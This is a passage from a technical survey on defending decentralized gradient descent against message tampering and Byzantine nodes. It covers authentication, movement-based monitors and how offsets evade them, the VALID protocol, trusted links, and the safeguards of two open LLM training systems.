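| Node 1 keeps using node 4's model from round 10 | 2.58 |
| Nodes 1 and 4 both stop using each other's models and add the weight to their own | 3.00 |

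*With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a start at 0.*

Leaving the message out is the same as counting it as 0. The next two treatments restore the row sum to 1. The first part of *Distributed Algorithms for Consensus and Coordination* (2011) describes both for pure averaging over unreliable links. The nodes still agree, but not necessarily on the true average, because the column sums are no longer 1. Using an old message does little harm if the attack starts after training has settled, but it keeps an outdated value in use if the attack starts early.

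The last treatment keeps the weights doubly stochastic only if node 4 learns that node 1 rejected its message. Node 1 can report this in its own authenticated messages. If the attacker blocks those too, node 4 also loses node 1's model, so the weights balance again. But the report arrives a round late, so an attacker who keeps switching links could still unbalance individual rounds.

Some averaging methods have nodes pass on shares of a quantity instead of copies of their models. The second part of *Distributed Algorithms for Consensus and Coordination* makes such a method tolerate lost messages by having nodes send running totals, so the next message to arrive also delivers the shares lost before it. *Newton-Raphson Consensus under asynchronous and lossy communications for peer-to-peer networks* (2017) explains that reusing the last message isn't enough for these methods, because the shares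 no longer add up to the original total. Running totals can't help if the attacker blocks a link forever.

If node 1 accepts 100 in every round, plain averaging ends at an average of 41.6, which is much worse than any of these outcomes. As long as a node restores its row sum to 1, it averages only true models, so the attacker can only remove information. An attacker who blocks enough links can still split the network or leave every node training alone.

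Authentication also needs fewer links than the trimmed mean, which requires a $(2b+1)$-robust network. A node that recognises false messages loses only the links they came on, at most $b$ per round, so a $(b+1)$-robust network is enough for agreement. The four fully connected nodes meet this condition for $b=1$, so the attack that split them into two pairs would fail.

### A monitor that measures movement

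Detection doesn't require keys. The monitoring node $m$ in the set-up of Anand and Bastianello, which watches the changes in its own model, reports no attack as long as

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\|x_m(k)-x_m(k-1)\|^2 \le \epsilon.$$

The reasoning is that DGD settles when there is no attack, so these changes should shrink to zero, and an attack that disturbs the settled state should make them grow again.

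A constant offset defeats this check once the models settle, because the changes are then zero even if the models settled at the wrong values. If the attack starts in the first round, the models' path to those values also looks normal. In the four-node example, the honest average follows $3\,(1-0.9^k)$ and the average under a constant offset of 4 follows $5.5\,(1-0.9^k)$. A node that doesn't know the optimum can't tell which curve is correct.

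Suppose node 3 is the monitor and uses $L=30$ and $\epsilon=0.9$, the values in Anand and Bastianello's numerical test. After the nodes have settled, an attacker starts adding 39 to every message from node 4 to node 1. Over the next 30 rounds, node 3's mean squared change is 0.88, just below the threshold of 0.9, while the network average climbs from 3 to about 26. After that, the models barely move, and the attacker can raise the offset by nearly another 39.

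Anand and Bastianello's Theorem 4.1 is the earlier result that the damage is unbounded if nothing limits the attack's energy (the sum of its squared additions). It also requires that the monitor is not the attacked node. When a link is tampered with, the false value enters at the receiver, so the attacked node in this case is node 1.

For a run of fixed length, the theorem is too strong on a complete network with equal weights. In such a network, every node's next model depends on the same average, so a limit on the monitor's movement also limits the attacked node's movement. But the limit on the attacked node grows with the length of the run.

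Placing the monitor at node 1 would expose the sudden offset of 39, because node 1's model would jump by almost 10 in the first round. But it would miss an attacker who raises the offset by 1 each round. Node 1 would then never move by more than 0.8 a round, which is below the threshold, while the network average would eventually climb by about 0.6 a round without limit.

The ten-node comparison, which slightly favoured the complete network, used one attacker, one monitor and a step size of 0.01. The losses had random curvatures of up to 20, and the attacker's mean squared addition was 1. The star, in which all nodes connect only to a central one, was the most vulnerable. (The paper calls the worst network "1-regular", which by elimination must mean the star.)

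The comparison gives little guidance on where to put a monitor, because it mixes the effect of the network's shape with that of distance. The attacker and monitor were direct neighbours in the complete network, two links apart in the star and further apart in the ring. Once the complete network has settled, an attack of this size can change the monitor's model by a mean square of a few hundredths at most. This is far below the alarm threshold of 0.9, so the monitor hardly restricted the attacker in that network.

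### Detecting an attack or reaching an acceptable model

When the four nodes come to rest under the constant offset of 4, their local gradients average 2.5 instead of 0, so the gradients reveal the tampering even though the nodes have stopped moving. *VALID* (Bakshi, Ghasvarianjahromi and colleagues, 2024) builds a test on this fact. Its protocol must reach the true optimum if all nodes are honest. If some are Byzantine, each honest node must either end with an acceptable model or raise an alarm.

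During training, the nodes run ordinary decentralized gradient descent without screening and send their neighbours both models and gradients. Afterwards they check the record in three stages:

1. They compare short hashes of the messages to find out whether each node sent the same values to all its neighbours and followed the update rule.
2. They estimate each node's final gradient and check that the gradients average nearly zero and that their mean squared size is at most a known limit $\delta$.
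3. They pass on any alarm, so that the other honest nodes raise it too.

The limit $\delta$ determines which models count as acceptable. At the optimum of 3, the four nodes have gradients of 3, 1, −1 and −3, with a mean square of 5, so $\delta$ must be at least 5. If node 4 is Byzantine and acts like a sensor with a different reading, it can bring the others to any model $\hat x$ with

$$|\hat x - 2| \le \sqrt{\frac{\delta - 2}{3}}$$

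without an alarm. For $\delta = 5$ that means anywhere from 1 to 3. Steering them to 100 by claiming a reading of 394 would pass only if $\delta$ were at least 28,814.

Sundaram and Gharesifard's theorem on exact methods doesn't apply to VALID, even though VALID can be exact in honest networks, because VALID assumes a known limit on how much the nodes' losses differ. Bakshi and colleagues prove that an adversary can steer any protocol of this kind to any acceptable model if the permitted data are varied enough. A better test therefore couldn't narrow the 1-to-3 range.

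The other assumptions are demanding too. The losses must be strongly convex and smooth, the randomness in losses and gradients must be limited, and the honest nodes must stay connected when the Byzantine nodes are removed. Under these assumptions, the squared error falls in proportion to $1/T$ over $T$ rounds.

Bakshi and colleagues tested the protocol on 20 nodes in two fully connected groups of ten, joined by two links. The nodes trained a small neural network on handwritten digits, with some images rotated so that the data differed between nodes. Without an attack, VALID did better than UBAR and a median version of BRIDGE. When one node added random noise to its messages, VALID's accuracy fell as the noise grew, while the accuracy of the two screening methods hardly changed. The gradient checks detected the attack, but Bakshi and colleagues set the checks' sensitivity using attack-free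 runs on the same kind of data, which a defender may not have.

VALID's guarantee covers Byzantine nodes but assumes that links deliver messages unchanged. If the attacker tampers only with links leaving one node, that node looks Byzantine to the others, so they keep the guarantee but it does not. If the attacker tampers with links from every node, no node is honest in the theorem's sense. This assumption about links is the obstacle, rather than the need for secure private keys that Fang and colleagues object to, because VALID's keys are random numbers that the nodes use in the hashes and publish later.

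An alarm also leaves the nodes without a model. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that they could then switch to a more conservative, Byzantine-resilient method or remove the adversaries first. VALID postpones screening until there is evidence of an attack, so honest runs avoid its drawbacks. But if the nodes simply restart after every alarm, an attacker can stop training from finishing by altering a few messages in each run.

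### Links that are known to be safe

The method of Liu and colleagues avoids having to detect attacks by relying on links known to be trustworthy. They suggest using physically isolated links with controlled access. The weight reports that receivers send over a protected channel serve the same purpose as node 1's notice to node 4 above.

Message authentication could make many more links trustworthy without special wiring. But it can't guarantee delivery, and the proof by Liu and colleagues requires the weight reports to arrive within the same round.

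The contribution of the untrusted links is less clear, since their messages only shift the weights and the trusted links have to connect the network without them. Most of the protection seems to come from the trusted links, with the filter making it safe to keep using messages from the untrusted ones.

### What recent open training systems do

Two recent systems for training language models over the internet show how operators handle this in practice. Neither runs plain DGD, but both combine updates from machines the operator doesn't control.

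Pluralis Research trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 330 contributed machines over 40 days. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how a central service admits each machine and gives it a signed credential containing its identity, its public key and an expiry date. When two machines connect, each checks the other's credential and signs the opening messages with its own private key, so a stolen credential is useless without the matching private key. The exchange also protects against replayed messages. Credentials expire quickly, and the operator excludes a machine by not renewing its credential.

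The description of this procedure covers opening a connection but doesn't specify how the machines protect the messages that follow. The system uses the networking library libp2p, whose standard secure channels would detect altered messages.

The system checks the values themselves less closely. Machines run by Pluralis average the model weights they receive, in proportion to the number of training samples each sender has processed, and the published procedure doesn't test for outliers. In a typical middle section of the model, 12 of the 16 machines belonged to contributors. A contributor with a valid credential could therefore send false weights and shift the average, much as a Byzantine node does in DGD. The admission service is meant to prevent this by checking that each machine runs unmodified software, but the description doesn't explain how it can verify that on hardware the contributor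 controls.

The system also shows that training can tolerate missing messages. If a contribution arrives too late, the averaging machines leave it out and rescale the remaining weights. In tests with a smaller model, training got worse only when participation in the averaging fell below about 85%. Those failures were random, whereas an attacker could choose which messages to block.

The training run for Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, took the opposite approach and let anyone with suitable hardware join without approval (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Each participant uploads its updates to its own cloud storage, and a validator decides which of them enter the next round. The validator tests each update on small batches of data to see whether it lowers the loss, and whether it helps more on the participant's assigned data than on other data. The system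 also scales updates relative to their median size so that a single huge update can't dominate.

An earlier training run of a 1.2-billion-parameter model used the same scoring system, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. Participants used a blockchain to publish the keys for reading their storage. Neither paper's description of communication mentions signatures on the updates themselves, so protection against alteration seems to depend on the storage provider and on limits on who can write to each participant's storage.

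In the 2025 run, each round combined 15 updates, but the validators could test only five for their effect on the loss. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring may miss some malicious participants, and that a harmful update can be included before its sender's score falls. Scaling limits the size of such an update but not its direction. Lidin and colleagues also found scores hard to compare when participants' models were allowed to drift apart, which would be a problem in DGD, where every node has a different model.
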